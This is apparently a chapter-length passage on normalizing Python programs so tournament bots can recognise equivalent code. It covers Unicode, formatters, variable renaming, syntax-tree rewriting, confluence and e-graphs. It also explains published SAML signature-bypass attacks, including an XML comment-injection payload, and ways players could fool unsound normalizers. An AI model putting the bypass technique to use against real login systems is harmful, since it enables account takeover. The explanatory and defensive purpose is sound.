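Names also have variants, since Python 3 accepts letters from most of the world's scripts. *PEP 3131* (von Löwis, 2007), the proposal behind this change, specified that Python converts all identifiers to the Unicode normal form NFKC while parsing and compares them in that form. NFKC replaces stylistic variants of a character with the ordinary one, and combines a letter and a separate accent into a single character where Unicode has one. On Python's bug tracker, mrabarnett (2017) gave the example of the double-struck 𝔹 used in mathematics, which becomes the Latin letter B, so 𝔹 and B are the same variable in a Python program.

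A normalizer that skips this conversion only misses some matches at this level. If it also renames variables, it could make a more serious error by treating one variable as two. Ruff is a checker and formatter for Python code, and its developers had to add the conversion to its tokenizer to match Python's behavior. They apply it only to names with characters outside ASCII (the basic English letters, digits and symbols), because converting every name would be too slow.

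Unicode normalization must apply only to names. In a message to the Python 3 mailing list, Ruohonen (2007) suggested normalizing the whole file, including strings, because an editor might convert the characters in a string when saving the file and change what the code means without anyone noticing. For a matching program, normalizing the whole file is unsound because it can make programs that behave differently match. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, so `len("é")` can be 1 in one file and 2 in another that looks the same.

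NFKC does not merge letters from different scripts that look alike. The *pre-PEP* on Unicode security, a draft guide for Python programmers, points out that `scope` in Latin letters and `scоpe` with a non-Latin letter are distinct identifiers. A program could set `move` to "C" and `mоve`, spelled with a Cyrillic "о", to "D". A version that returns the first variable cooperates, while one that returns the second looks identical on screen but defects.

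Converting look-alikes to a common letter would merge those two versions, while keeping them apart can at worst lose a match. Von Löwis left the detection of look-alikes as an open issue, partly because it seems to require comparing two names, whereas a parser would have to warn about a single name. His proposal also requires the identifiers in Python's standard library to be ASCII. A tournament could require entire entries to be ASCII, which would remove both the look-alike letters and the accents.

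### A formatter as a normalizer

Programmers already use formatters, which are tools that rewrite code in a standard layout. Go comes with gofmt, and Black is a popular formatter for Python. According to its documentation, Black mostly ignores the existing layout, puts each statement on one line if it fits, prefers double quotes, and writes `0XAB` as `0xAB`.

Black alone does not merge V1 with BASE, because it corrects V1's indentation and blanks but keeps comments and single empty lines inside functions. Some of its other rules also depend on the original text. If a list ends with an optional comma, Black puts each item on its own line, and the comment `# fmt: off` switches formatting off for the code after it. This behavior is convenient for programmers, but it leaves many variants unmatched. A tournament would have to remove comments and empty lines separately.

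The more useful part for a matching program is Black's safety check. Black parses the code before and after formatting and compares the two abstract syntax trees, the structures that a parser builds from source text without its layout. If they differ, Black reports an error. Nobody has to prove that the whole formatter is correct, because the check examines each result as it comes. The documentation lists three exceptions:

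- Black removes whitespace at the start and end of docstrings and corrects their indentation.
- It may add or remove parentheses in `del` statements, which changes the tree but not the behavior.
- It may move comments, including type comments, which Python has been able to keep in the tree since version 3.8.

The docstring exception is unsound in a program game. A program can cooperate if its docstring is `"""C"""` and defect if it is `"""C """`, and Black formats both versions identically. Black's developers argue that all the real uses of docstrings they know of ignore this whitespace. That is a good reason for a tool whose users want their code to keep working, but a player looking for an exploit can deliberately write a program that depends on the whitespace.

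The check has also had bugs. The release notes for Black 24.3.0 describe one that let through incorrect changes to certain f-strings (strings with code inside them). After the fix, Black stopped with an error on such strings until it could support them. A CliqueBot can handle such an error by comparing the raw texts instead, which loses some matches but accepts no wrong ones.

Black's *Change Log* records further cases from October 2026. Version 26.10.0 keeps the redundant-looking parentheses in `(x): int = 5`, because without them Python adds `x` to a table of annotations that the program can read. Version 26.10.1 stops Black from moving an encoding declaration into the first two lines of a file. The declaration is an ordinary comment unless it is in those lines, where it changes how Python reads the file.

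Players also need to use the same release of the same formatter. Black's stability policy is that code formatted by one release will stay unchanged under any other release from the same calendar year. But in rare cases, two releases from the same year may format previously unformatted code differently, so their normal forms may not match. *Known Deviations from Black* lists intentional differences between Black and Ruff, another formatter, such as how to lay out a statement with comments at the ends of its lines.

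### The SAML login flaw

Normalization can also fail when one part of a system checks the normal form and another uses the original text. Duo Labs' *Duo Finds SAML Vulnerabilities Affecting Multiple Implementations* (February 2018) described how this happened in login software.

SAML is a standard that lets people log in to many services through one identity provider. The provider writes a short document with the user's name, signs it cryptographically, and sends it to the service through the user's browser. The signature is supposed to prevent the user from changing the name. The document is in XML, a format in which the same information can have many layouts, so the provider signs a normal form of it, usually one that leaves out comments.

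An attacker first needs a real account with a suitable name, such as `user@user.com.evil.com`. After logging in, the attacker adds an empty comment to the signed document:

```xml
<NameID>user@user.com<!---->.evil.com</NameID>
```

The service computes the normal form, which drops the attacker's seven-character comment, and finds that the signature is valid. It then reads the name from the original document. In several XML libraries, the usual function for this returns only the text before the first comment, so the service logs the attacker in as `user@user.com`.

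Neither part was clearly wrong by itself. Duo Labs call the behavior of lxml, one of the libraries, unintuitive but technically correct, because a comment does split the text into two pieces. Another Python library with almost the same interface returned the whole name. The flaw affected software from several vendors, including Duo's own gateway, and CERT/CC's *Multiple SAML libraries may allow authentication bypass via incorrect XML canonicalization* (2018) later listed more affected products.

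A similar flaw in handling comments appeared in 2025 in xml-crypto, a JavaScript library. The signature covers a digest, a short code computed from the document, and the service must check that the digest matches the document. WorkOS's *SAMLStorm* (2025) explains that the signature check ignored comments, while the digest check read the first item in the digest field even if it was a comment. An attacker could write a new document, put its digest in a comment before the original digest, and pass both checks. The 2018 flaw only let an attacker cut a name short, but this one let an attacker log in as any user.

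Two parsers can also read the same document differently for reasons other than comments. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* (2025) describes an attack on ruby-saml, a library that used two XML parsers during verification. Researchers built documents in which each parser found a different signature. The library then checked a genuine signature from one part of the document and a forged digest from another, without checking that they belonged together. GitHub advises taking information only from the exact part that passed verification, and notes that doing so would have kept the library secure in this case, even with two parsers.

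Duo Labs suggested two kinds of repair that also apply to program games. One is to keep comments in the normal form, so that adding a comment invalidates the signature. A CliqueBot that did this would no longer tolerate differences in comments. The other is to read the name from the normal form after checking it. A tournament would do the equivalent by executing the same text that it compared.

A tournament could run N(x) in place of each entry x if N(x) is itself a working program, as Blass and Gurevich's strict sense of normal form requires. Any entry with the same normal form as BASE would then run the same code as BASE. If that code still behaves like BASE, none of these entries can defect against it, even if the normalizer mishandles other programs. In the encoding example, both programs would run from the text that the normalizer had already decoded, so the declaration would have no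 effect. Similarly, an extra empty line would not affect a program that chooses its move from its own line numbers, which Python makes available.

A faulty normalizer could still change what a player's program does. The player can check for this before the tournament by normalizing the file and testing the result.

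## Renamed variables

BASE and V2 still don't match after layout normalization, because their parameters have different names. Such differences are hard to avoid when players agree on a strategy and then write their programs separately.

Players faced this problem in a 2013 tournament on the forum LessWrong. Under the rules in *prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, they submitted programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and each program received its opponent's source. Players could describe their programs' behavior to each other but could not copy each other's code. One reader posted CliqueBot in a few lines of pseudocode. Another asked that its equality test ignore differences that don't affect what a program does, such as variable names. This reader knew that no perfect test exists and suggested a fast approximation that would miss some equivalent programs.

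### Bound names, free names and capture

A name is bound in a piece of code if that code introduces it, for example as a function's parameter. The binding's scope is the part of the program where the name refers to that binding. A name is free if the code uses it but doesn't introduce it. In the function `play` of BASE, `theirs` and `mine` are bound and `norm` is free, because the tournament supplies it.

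Two programs are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their bound variables. The term comes from the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's minimal language of functions. There, λx. x is the function that returns its argument, and λx. y ignores its argument and returns the value of the free variable y. *A simple formalization of alpha-equivalence* (Apinis and Ahman, 2025) gives the example of λx. λy. y, λa. λb. b and λy. λx. x, which all take two arguments and return the second.

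Church's renaming rule allows any new name that doesn't already occur in the term. Without this condition, a free name can become bound by accident, which is called capture. *The Formalization of two Computational Models in Dafny* (2026) shows the smallest case, where replacing y with x in λx. y gives λx. x, a different function. In BASE, renaming `theirs` to `norm` would produce the test `norm(norm) == norm(mine)`, and the program would crash when it tried to call a string as a function.

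Free names must stay as they are. The following variant, V2-RAW, replaces the free name `norm` with `str`, a built-in Python function that returns a string unchanged:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    # cooperate only with a match
    if str(theirs) == str(mine):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

V2-RAW is the original CliqueBot, which compares raw texts. If a normalizer treats `norm` and `str` as interchangeable, BASE finds a match and cooperates. The raw texts differ, so V2-RAW defects and gets 5.

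Alpha-equivalence is easy to test directly. Apinis and Ahman's method goes through two terms in parallel, listing the parameters it passes in each. Two variables correspond if they refer to parameters at the same place in the two lists, or if both are free and have the same name. For λx. λy. x and λa. λb. b, the lists are [x, y] and [a, b]. The first term uses the outer parameter and the second uses the inner one, so the terms are not equivalent. Apinis and Ahman proved the method correct in Rocq, a system for computer-checked proofs.

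### Two standard namings

A normalizer needs a standard text for each program instead of a test on pairs. One way to get it is to number the bound variables in the order in which the program first binds them. BASE binds `theirs` first and `mine` second, so they become `v0` and `v1`. V2 binds `a` and then `b`, which get the same new names. After the layout normalization from the previous section, both programs become:

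```python
def play ( v0 , v1 ) :
 if norm ( v0 ) == norm ( v1 ) :
  return "C"
 else :
  return "D"
```

BASE and V2 now match. The normalizer has to give each binding its own number, because an inner function may reuse a name from an outer one for a different variable. It also has to avoid capture if the program already uses `v0` as a free name. It can skip any number that would cause a clash, and since alpha-equivalent programs have the same free names, it will skip the same numbers in each of them.

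The other standard naming has no names for bound variables at all. Nicolaas de Bruijn's indices replace each use of a bound variable with the number of other functions that begin between that use and the function that binds it. Take the term λx. x (λy. x y), and write indices with a percent sign to distinguish them from ordinary numbers:

- The first x is directly inside the function that binds it, so it becomes %0.
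- The second x is also inside λy, so it becomes %1.
- The y is directly inside λy, so it becomes %0.

The result is λ. %0 (λ. %1 %0). The term λa. a (λb. a b) gives the same result. A variable's index depends on where it occurs, so x appears here as both %0 and %1, and %0 also stands for the variable bound by the inner λ.

A Python function with two parameters can be treated as two nested functions, one for each parameter. In BASE, `mine` is then the inner parameter and `theirs` the outer one, so the test becomes `norm(%1) == norm(%0)`. V2 gives the same test, with `b` as `%0` and `a` as `%1`.

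If scopes are resolved correctly, each method gives two programs the same result exactly when the programs are alpha-equivalent. Numbered names suit a tournament better because the normal form is still a Python program that the organizer can run. Indices also fit Python's scoping rules less neatly, because an assignment anywhere in a function normally makes the name local to the whole function and doesn't open an inner function to count.

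Neither method matches all programs that a reader would call the same. If a player swaps the two sides of BASE's comparison, the test becomes `norm(v1) == norm(v0)`. The program behaves as before but no longer matches.

### Blind and consistent renaming

Some clone detectors normalize names more aggressively. NiCad, which Cordy and Roy describe in *The NiCad Clone Detector*, offers two kinds of renaming. Blind renaming replaces every identifier with `X`. Consistent renaming gives each distinct identifier its own number, so that repeated uses of a name remain recognizable.

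Blind renaming turns BASE's test into `X(X) == X(X)`. That is also the result for V2-SELF, a variant that compares its own normal form with itself:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    # cooperate only with a match
    if norm(mine) == norm(mine):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

V2-SELF always cooperates, like the program with two `"C"` branches discussed earlier. It matches BASE under blind renaming, but the two are not in equilibrium, because the player with BASE can get 5 by switching to a program that always defects.

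Blind renaming also gives BASE and V2-RAW the same normal form. Even two copies of BASE are then not in equilibrium, because a player can switch to V2-RAW and get a payoff of 5. V2-RAW is in BASE's class but defects against BASE, which the equilibrium condition for normalizing CliqueBots rules out.

These matches help find copied code. *Clones in Deep Learning Code* (2021) used NiCad's blind renaming to look for type 2 clones of at least five lines, allowing no other differences. BASE has exactly five lines without its comment, so a search with these settings would report BASE and V2-SELF as a pair.

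Consistent renaming separates BASE from V2-SELF. The idea goes back to Baker's *On Finding Duplication and Near-Duplication in Large Software Systems*, which describes a tool called dup. *Set Parameterized Matching via Multi-Layer Hashing* (2026) explains that Baker's method replaces each symbol with the distance back to its previous occurrence, and that two strings match exactly when these distances agree. In a simplified version that counts only parameters and uses 0 for a first occurrence, BASE's `theirs`, `mine`, `theirs`, `mine` becomes 0, 0, 2, 2. V2 gives the same sequence, but V2-SELF uses `theirs`, `mine`, `mine`, `mine`, which becomes 0, 0, 1, 1.

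But consistency alone is not enough, because if the renaming includes free names, `norm` in BASE and `str` in V2-RAW get the same number and the two programs match again. Ignoring scope can also lose matches. The terms λx. x (λx. y x) and λa. a (λb. y b) are alpha-equivalent, but no consistent substitution turns one into the other, because x would have to become a in one place and b in another.

### Changed literals

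Clone type 2 also allows changes to literals, but a matching program must not ignore those changes. As described earlier, replacing every literal with the same token lets V2-SWAP match BASE, defect and get a payoff of 5.

Renaming literals consistently is unsound because it can match programs that behave differently. Baker's dup tolerates systematic substitution of constants as well as variable names, so it would match a program with a copy that swaps `"C"` and `"D"` throughout. In both programs, the first literal becomes number 1 and the second becomes number 2. Erasing only numbers is also unsound, since `return "CD"[0]` cooperates and `return "CD"[1]` defects.

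The table shows which variants match BASE under each rule. Only V2 should match.

| Rule | V2 | V2-SELF | V2-RAW | V2-SWAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number bound variables only | yes | no | no | no |
| Number all identifiers consistently | yes | no | yes | no |
| Replace all identifiers with `X` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Number all identifiers and literals consistently | yes | no | yes | yes |

For a program game, the safe part of type 2 is narrow: bound variables, and only those whose names nothing else uses.

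### Names that affect behavior

The tournament finds the function `play` by its name. If a player renames it `decide`, the file no longer works as an entry, even though the function's body is unchanged. Exported names, which code outside the file uses, must therefore stay the same.

Parameter names can also matter to callers. Python lets a call state which parameter each argument is for:

```python
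def pick(a, b):
    return a

def play(theirs, mine):
    return pick(a="C", b="D")
```

This program always cooperates. Suppose another player changes the first function to `def pick(b, a): return b` and leaves the call alone. The new function is alpha-equivalent to the original, but the call now returns "D". A normalizer that replaces the parameter names with numbered ones but keeps the names in the call gives both programs the same normal form. To avoid this, a normalizer must either leave a function's parameter names alone if any call might use them, or rename the parameters and the calls together.

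Similarly, Python can make dictionary keys from names as well as from ordinary string literals in quotation marks. The expression `dict(C=0)` creates a dictionary with the key "C", so the `C` is data even though it looks like a variable. A program that runs `return max(dict(C=0))` returns that key and so cooperates, while one with `D` in place of `C` defects.

Finally, a program can use reflection, which means inspecting its own code while it runs:

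```python
def play(C, mine):
    return play.__code__.co_varnames[0]
```

This function returns the name of its first parameter, so it cooperates as written but defects if the player renames that parameter to `D`. Other programs can look up a variable by building its name as a string, which is harder to detect. A cautious normalizer would rename variables only in programs that use features from a permitted list and no others, and would compare all other programs token by token.

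Alternatively, the tournament could run the normal forms. Both versions of the reflection example would then return "v0", which is not a legal move, but they would at least behave alike. In the `pick` example, both would crash because the renamed function has no parameter called `a`. The original names might still affect the decision of a language model that reads the original source.

### Hashing parts of a program

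A tournament that compares whole programs can compute a short code, called a hash, from each normal form and compare the hashes. Howard's suggestion that players compare only the subroutines they use would require comparing parts of programs, which is harder.

The usual way to hash a syntax tree is to compute each node's hash from the hashes of its children. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) explains why this fails with bound variables. The expressions x + 2 and y + 2 need different hashes, because x and y may have different values. But λx. x + 2 and λy. y + 2 need the same hash, which can't be computed from the unrelated hashes of their bodies.

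De Bruijn indices don't solve the problem, because a variable's index depends on what surrounds it. In λt. foo (λx. x + t) (λy. λx. x + t), the function λx. x + t occurs twice, but the first occurrence becomes λ. %0 + %1 and the second becomes λ. %0 + %2, because the second is also inside λy. Different functions can also become identical. In λt. foo (λx. t * (x + 1)) (λy. λx. y * (x + 1)), the two λx functions use different outer variables, but both become λ. %1 * (%0 + 1).

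An older method, called locally nameless, converts each part to indices separately and keeps its free names. The results are correct, but the method processes a function's whole body again for each enclosing function, so the time can grow with the square of the program's size.

Maziarz and colleagues instead store each expression's structure, with every free variable replaced by a blank, and a map of where each free variable occurs. For x + 2, the structure is "blank + 2" and the map lists x at the left position. For y + 2, the structure is the same but the map lists y. When the algorithm reaches λx or λy, it removes that variable from the map and records its position in the structure. The functions λx. x + 2 and λy. y + 2 then have identical structures and empty maps, so their hashes are equal.

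Joining two expressions requires merging their maps, and the algorithm saves time by changing only the entries from the smaller map. Each time a node is on the smaller side of a merge, the expression that contains it at least doubles in size. This can happen at most about log₂ n times in a program with n nodes, so there are at most about n log n changes. Finding the place in the map for each change takes up to log n time, so the total time grows as n (log n)².

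The algorithm combines the hashes of the map's entries with XOR, so it does not have to hash the whole map again after each change. XOR is an operation on bits that undoes itself when applied twice, so removing an entry takes one more XOR. On a machine learning program with 12,975 nodes, this method took 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 820 for the locally nameless method.

Two different expressions can still get the same hash by chance. With 128-bit hashes, the probability of any such collision in a program with a billion nodes is less than one in ten billion, assuming the hash functions are chosen at random. Maziarz and colleagues point out that someone who knows the functions in advance can search for a collision. A player could look for a defector with the same hash as BASE, so the tournament should choose the functions after entries close, or compare the full normal forms.

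*Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and Geuvers, 2024) also takes into account where a part's free variables are bound. If a program contains two copies of the function λx. x t (λy. x t), both using the same outer variable t, the expression x t occurs four times. Maziarz and colleagues first give every binding a different name, so the two functions use x₁ and x₂, and their method matches x₁ t only with the other x₁ t. The newer method matches all four occurrences because the two functions that bind x are equivalent.

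The newer method is also faster, taking time proportional to n log n, and needs no initial renaming. However, a change in one place may alter the hashes of parts elsewhere, whereas the older method can reuse those hashes. Blaauwbroek and colleagues applied their method to more than 520,000 definitions, theorems and proofs from Coq, the proof system now called Rocq. Merging equivalent parts reduced the number of nodes by 88%, to about 250 million.

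### The Unison language

Unison is a programming language that identifies every definition by a hash of its syntax tree. Unison's *The big idea* gives the example `increment n = n + 1`. Before hashing, Unison replaces the parameter `n` with a numbered reference and the addition function with that function's own hash. It stores the name `increment` separately, so renaming the function doesn't affect the hash.

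Unison therefore ignores more names than alpha-equivalence does. If one player calls a helper function `norm` and another calls it `tidy`, their programs can still match, as long as the two helpers have the same hash. V2-RAW would not match BASE, because `str` and `norm` have different definitions and so different hashes. V2-SWAP would not match either, because literals are part of the hash.

Two functions that call each other are hard to hash because each function's hash would have to include the other's. This resembles the earlier problem of two CliqueBots that list each other's full texts. Unison computes one hash for the whole group and identifies each function by that hash and its position in the group. To set the positions, it hashes each function without its references to the others and sorts the functions by those hashes.

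In *Unison 1.0 released with stable language, cloud deployment, and improved tools*, Fla (2025) reported the first stable release of the Unison language in November 2025. By then, programmers had published more than 139,000 definitions, according to Unison. The developers' cloud service runs on the language.

Ignoring names caused trouble with data types. Unison's *Unique types* describes one type for the four suits of cards and another for the four compass points. If types are identified only by their structure, these two are the same type, and a program can pass a direction to a function that expects a suit. Marking a type as unique prevents this, because Unison then includes a newly generated identifier in the type's hash. According to Unison's *User-defined data types*, types are now unique unless the programmer asks for a structural one.

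In a program game, that default can prevent a match. If two players separately declare the same type `Move`, Unison generates a different identifier for each declaration, so programs that use one type get different hashes from programs that use the other. To match, the players would have to share one declaration or mark the type as structural.

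## Syntax trees and rewriting rules

V4 behaves like BASE, but it negates the condition and swaps the branches, so standardizing layout and variable names doesn't make the two match. To undo such a change, a normalizer has to identify the condition and the branches in the text. A program's abstract syntax tree, which Black builds for its safety check, labels these parts.

### What a parser removes by itself

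Python's standard library includes a module, `ast`, that gives programs access to Python's own parser. For BASE, the parser builds a node for the function `play`, which contains a single `If` node. The function `ast.dump` prints that node as follows, here slightly shortened:

```
If(
    test=Compare(
        left=Call(func=Name('norm'), args=[Name('theirs')]),
        ops=[Eq()],
        comparators=[Call(func=Name('norm'), args=[Name('mine')])]),
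    body=[Return(value=Constant('C'))],
    orelse=[Return(value=Constant('D'))])
```

The comment, the indentation and the colons have no nodes. The tree also omits the quotation marks, because a `Constant` node holds the string itself, so `'C'` and `"C"` produce the same tree. Adding a pair of parentheses around the condition doesn't change the tree either. According to the Python documentation's *ast* page, `elif` has no node of its own, and the parser stores it as another `If` node inside the `else` part.

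Parentheses that change an expression's meaning also change its syntax tree. In Python, `x < 4 < 3` tests whether x is less than 4 and 4 is less than 3, so it is never true. But `(x < 4) < 3` compares a truth value with 3, and since Python treats true as 1 and false as 0, it is true for every number x. Deleting the parentheses from the text would make the two expressions identical. The tree also records the parentheses in `(x): int = 5`, which Black now keeps.

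Most nodes store the line and column numbers of the text they came from. By default, `ast.dump` omits these numbers, and `ast.compare`, added in Python 3.14, ignores them when comparing trees. The output of `ast.dump` is an invariant but not a normal form in Blass and Gurevich's sense, because it isn't a Python program. `ast.unparse` turns a tree back into source code that parses to an equivalent tree, so parsing and then unparsing a program gives a normal form that a tournament can run.

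A few cosmetic differences remain. Python marks strings that have the old prefix `u`, so `u"C"` and `"C"` give different output even though the strings are equal. Output can also differ between Python versions. The documentation warns that the abstract syntax may change with each release, and since version 3.13 `ast.dump` has left out empty lists by default.

It also warns that a large or complex enough text can crash the Python interpreter during parsing. A player could submit such a file to crash every opponent that tries to normalize it. A tournament should therefore parse all entries in a separate process before the games and reject any that fail.

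In the test set, parsing gives V1 the same tree as BASE but absorbs no other variant. V2's tree contains the names `a` and `b`, so it still needs numbered variables. V4's `If` node looks like this, with the comparison from BASE abbreviated:

```
If(
    test=UnaryOp(op=Not(), operand=Compare(...)),
    body=[Return(value=Constant('D'))],
    orelse=[Return(value=Constant('C'))])
```

### Rewriting rules and where they fail

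A rewriting rule consists of a pattern and a replacement, written pattern → replacement. Letters in the pattern stand for arbitrary parts of a program. *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (Suciu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) defines rules so that the replacement may use only letters that occur in the pattern, and so that a rule may apply anywhere inside a larger expression. A normalizer applies its rules until none matches, and the result is a final form.

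The normalizer is sound if every rule preserves behavior wherever it applies, but a single bad rule can make it unsound. Compilers use many similar rules to speed up code, but four kinds are enough to remove the most common differences between short programs. The obvious version of each kind is unsound in at least one case.

**Expanding shorthand.** Python programmers can write `return "C" if m else "D"` instead of a full `if` statement, and `x += 1` instead of `x = x + 1`. The parser keeps both pairs apart, so a normalizer needs rules that replace the short form with the long one. The rule for `+=` fails if finding the target has a side effect, meaning that it changes something else in the program:

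```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    spare = [0, 0]
    tally = [5]
    tally[spare.pop()] += 1
    return "C" if spare else "D"
```

The call `spare.pop()` removes an item from the list `spare`. Python evaluates the target of `+=` once, so `tally[spare.pop()] += 1` leaves one item in the list and the program cooperates. The long form, `tally[spare.pop()] = tally[spare.pop()] + 1`, removes both items, so the program defects.

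**Folding constants.** A normalizer can replace `"ABC"[2]` with `"C"`, because the result is always the same. It's tempting to go further and collect constants from different parts of a sum, turning `x + 0.2 + 0.3` into `x + 0.5`. But computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the grouping matters:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    x = 0.1
    return "C" if x + 0.2 + 0.3 == 0.6 else "D"
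```

Python computes the sum from left to right and gets 0.6000000000000001, so the program defects. After the rewrite, the sum is exactly the number that Python stores for 0.6, and the program cooperates. Folding can also take too long. The value of `9 ** 9 ** 9` has about 370 million digits, and a player could put the expression in a branch that never runs to stall any normalizer that tries to compute it.

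**Sorting operands.** The previous section left unmatched the variant of BASE that swaps the two sides of the comparison. Putting the operands of `==` in a standard order fixes this. The same rule is unsound for `or`, even though the order makes no difference in logic. Python evaluates the operands of `or` from left to right, stops at the first one that counts as true, and returns it. Nonempty strings count as true, so sorting would give the same form to `return "C" or "D"`, which cooperates, and `return "D" or "C"`, which defects. Sorting the operands of `+` is also unsound for strings, because `+` joins them in the order given.

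A normalizer must number variables before it sorts. If it sorts by the original names, BASE's `norm(mine)` moves ahead of `norm(theirs)`, while V2's `norm(a)` stays ahead of `norm(b)`. The two programs then list their parameters in opposite orders, and numbering the variables afterward can't fix this.

**Standard polarity.** Programmers can state a condition positively or negatively. Two natural rules remove negations:

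- The branch rule: `if not c: A else: B` → `if c: B else: A`
- The inequality rule: `not (a == b)` → `a != b`

The branch rule is safe for any condition. The inequality rule assumes that `!=` is the opposite of `==`, but Python lets programmers overload operators, which means defining what they do for a new type of object:

```python
class Odd:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
    def __ne__(self, other):
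        return True

def play(theirs, mine):
    if not (Odd() == 0):
        return "D"
    else:
        return "C"
```

An `Odd` object is both equal and unequal to everything, so the program cooperates as written but defects if the inequality rule changes its condition from `not (Odd() == 0)` to `Odd() != 0`. The rule also must not rewrite chained comparisons. If `a` is 1 and `b` and `c` are both 2, `not (a == b == c)` is true but `a != b != c` is false.

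The usual remedy is to attach a condition to each rule, for example that both operands are ordinary strings. Such conditions are hard to check in Python because its variables have no fixed types. BASE is an easy case, since the tournament guarantees that `norm` returns a string and has no side effects. The normalizer only has to check that the entry doesn't replace `norm` with its own function. When the normalizer can't establish a condition, it should leave the code unchanged.

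### Termination and confluence

Sound rules can still make a poor normalizer. They may run forever or turn the same program into different final forms depending on the order in which they are applied.

A set of rules terminates if no program allows an endless series of rewrites. The rule `a == b` → `b == a` does not terminate, because it can swap the same two operands forever. A sorting rule avoids this by swapping only operands that are out of order. We can prove that a set of rules terminates by finding a non-negative whole number that falls with every rewrite. For example, the branch rule and the inequality rule together terminate because each rewrite lowers the number of `not`s in the program by one.

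A set of rules is confluent if any two results of rewriting the same program can reach a common form through further rewriting. Confluent rules that terminate give every program exactly one final form, whatever the order of the steps.

Checking confluence directly would mean following rewriting sequences of every length. Local confluence is easier to check because it concerns only pairs of single rewrites. It holds if, whenever one rewrite turns u into v and another turns u into w, v and w can be rewritten to a common form. Max Newman proved in 1942 that local confluence implies confluence when the rules terminate, a result known as Newman's lemma.

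For the proof, suppose that a program u has final forms v and w, and that every program the rules can produce from u has only one final form. Let v₀ be the program after the first step toward v, and w₀ the program after the first step toward w. By local confluence, v₀ and w₀ can both reach some program t. The final form of t is then a final form of both v₀ and w₀, so it must equal both v and w, which are therefore the same. Because the rules terminate, this argument can start from programs already in final form and work back to all the others.

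Local confluence doesn't guarantee a single normal form unless the rules also terminate. Consider four rules on single letters: a → b, b → a, a → c and b → d. They are locally confluent, because a rewrites in one step to b or c, which can both end as c, and b rewrites to a or d, which can both end as d. But a can end as either c or d. The rules don't terminate, because a and b can turn into each other forever.

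### Two final forms for V4

V4 shows how two harmless rules can interfere with each other. Its decision, with x for `norm(theirs)` and y for `norm(mine)`, is:

```python
if not (x == y):
    return "D"
else:
    return "C"
```

If the branch rule comes first, it removes the `not` and exchanges the branches:

```python
if x == y:
    return "C"
else:
    return "D"
```

This is BASE, and neither rule applies to it. If the inequality rule comes first, it changes only the condition:

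```python
if x != y:
    return "D"
else:
    return "C"
```

Neither rule applies here either, because the `not` that the branch rule needs is gone. V4 therefore has two final forms, and only one matches BASE. Since the rules terminate, Newman's lemma implies that they are not locally confluent, and these two results are a counterexample to local confluence.

Which rule applies depends on an ordinary implementation detail, the order in which the normalizer processes the tree. The tree-rewriting tool in Python's `ast` module lets the user process a node before or after the parts inside it. A normalizer that starts with the whole `if` applies the branch rule and matches V4 with BASE. One that starts with the condition applies the inequality rule, and the two programs defect against each other.

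Always applying the branch rule first would make V4 match BASE. But if a player writes `x != y` from the start, the resulting program, V4-NE, is already in final form, so no order of these two rules can match it with BASE.

Reversing the inequality rule solves both problems. It now reads `a != b` → `not (a == b)`:

- BASE contains neither `!=` nor `not`, so it stays as it is.
- V4 contains no `!=`, so only the branch rule applies, and the result is BASE.
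- V4-NE first becomes V4, and then the branch rule turns it into BASE.

The reversed rule adds a `not`, so the earlier proof of termination no longer works. However, if each `!=` counts as 2 and each `not` as 1, the total falls by 1 with every step, so rewriting still terminates. The rules are also locally confluent because their patterns never overlap. If an `!=` occurs inside a larger `if`, rewriting it before or after the branches are swapped gives the same result. BASE, V4 and V4-NE now reach the same final form regardless of the order in which the rules are applied. V2-SWAP still reaches a different one because its `"D"` remains in the branch for a match.

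### Knuth–Bendix completion

Finding the right direction by hand is feasible for two rules, but not for two hundred. In 1970, Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published a procedure that searches for a terminating and confluent set of rules. Its input is a set of equations and an ordering that determines which of two expressions is simpler. The procedure works as follows:

1. Turn each equation into a rule that replaces the less simple side with the simpler one.
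2. Find the smallest expressions on which two patterns overlap, so that both rules apply but may interfere. These give rise to what are known as critical pairs.
3. Rewrite both results of each overlap as far as possible.
4. If they end in different forms, add a new rule from one to the other, and check the new rule for overlaps as well.

The original branch and inequality rules overlap on `if not (a == b): A else: B`. The results are `if a == b: B else: A` and `if a != b: A else: B`, which no rule can simplify further. If the ordering treats `==` as simpler than `!=`, completion adds this rule:

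`if a != b: A else: B` → `if a == b: B else: A`

With it, V4's second final form also turns into BASE. No overlaps remain to repair, so the procedure stops. This repair keeps the original inequality rule, so a negated comparison outside an `if` becomes `!=`, whereas the reversed rule would leave the `not` in place.

Completion doesn't always succeed. For the three standard axioms of a group, a basic structure in algebra, it finishes with ten rules that are enough to decide whether any two expressions are equal in every group. For some other equations it keeps adding rules forever. It can also fail on an equation such as a + b = b + a, where neither side is simpler. Later versions can continue past such equations, but they may still run forever.

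### Equality saturation

Equality saturation avoids choosing a direction for the rules by keeping every form they produce. It stores these forms in an e-graph, a data structure older than the method itself. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) traces the e-graph to work on automated theorem proving by Kozen in 1977 and Nelson in 1980. Suciu and colleagues credit Tate and colleagues with the term "equality saturation" and say that a 2021 tool called egg made the method practical.

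An e-graph groups expressions into e-classes, sets of expressions known to be equal. The members of an e-class are called e-nodes, and each consists of an operator and a list of e-classes for its operands. An e-node represents many expressions because any member of an operand's class can take that operand's place. Suciu and colleagues give an example with seven nested uses of a function f and one rule that allows g in place of f. An e-graph with four classes and seven nodes represents all 2⁷ = 128 versions.

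The process starts with an e-graph that contains only V4. The inequality rule adds `x != y` to the class of the condition, but `not (x == y)` stays there. The branch rule can therefore still match the `not`, and it adds BASE's `if` to the class of the whole statement. That class then contains V4, V4-NE and BASE, whichever rule is applied first.

*Pudding* (2026), a compiler for computing inside memory chips, uses e-graphs for the same reason. In its example, MAJ returns the majority value of three bits, so MAJ(a, b, MAJ(a, c, c)) simplifies to MAJ(a, b, c) because two of the three inner inputs are equal. But a regrouping rule can first turn the original expression into MAJ(a, c, MAJ(a, b, c)), where no MAJ has a repeated input. An ordinary rewriter would then miss the simplification, but an e-graph can still find it because it keeps the original expression.

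#### What it can decide

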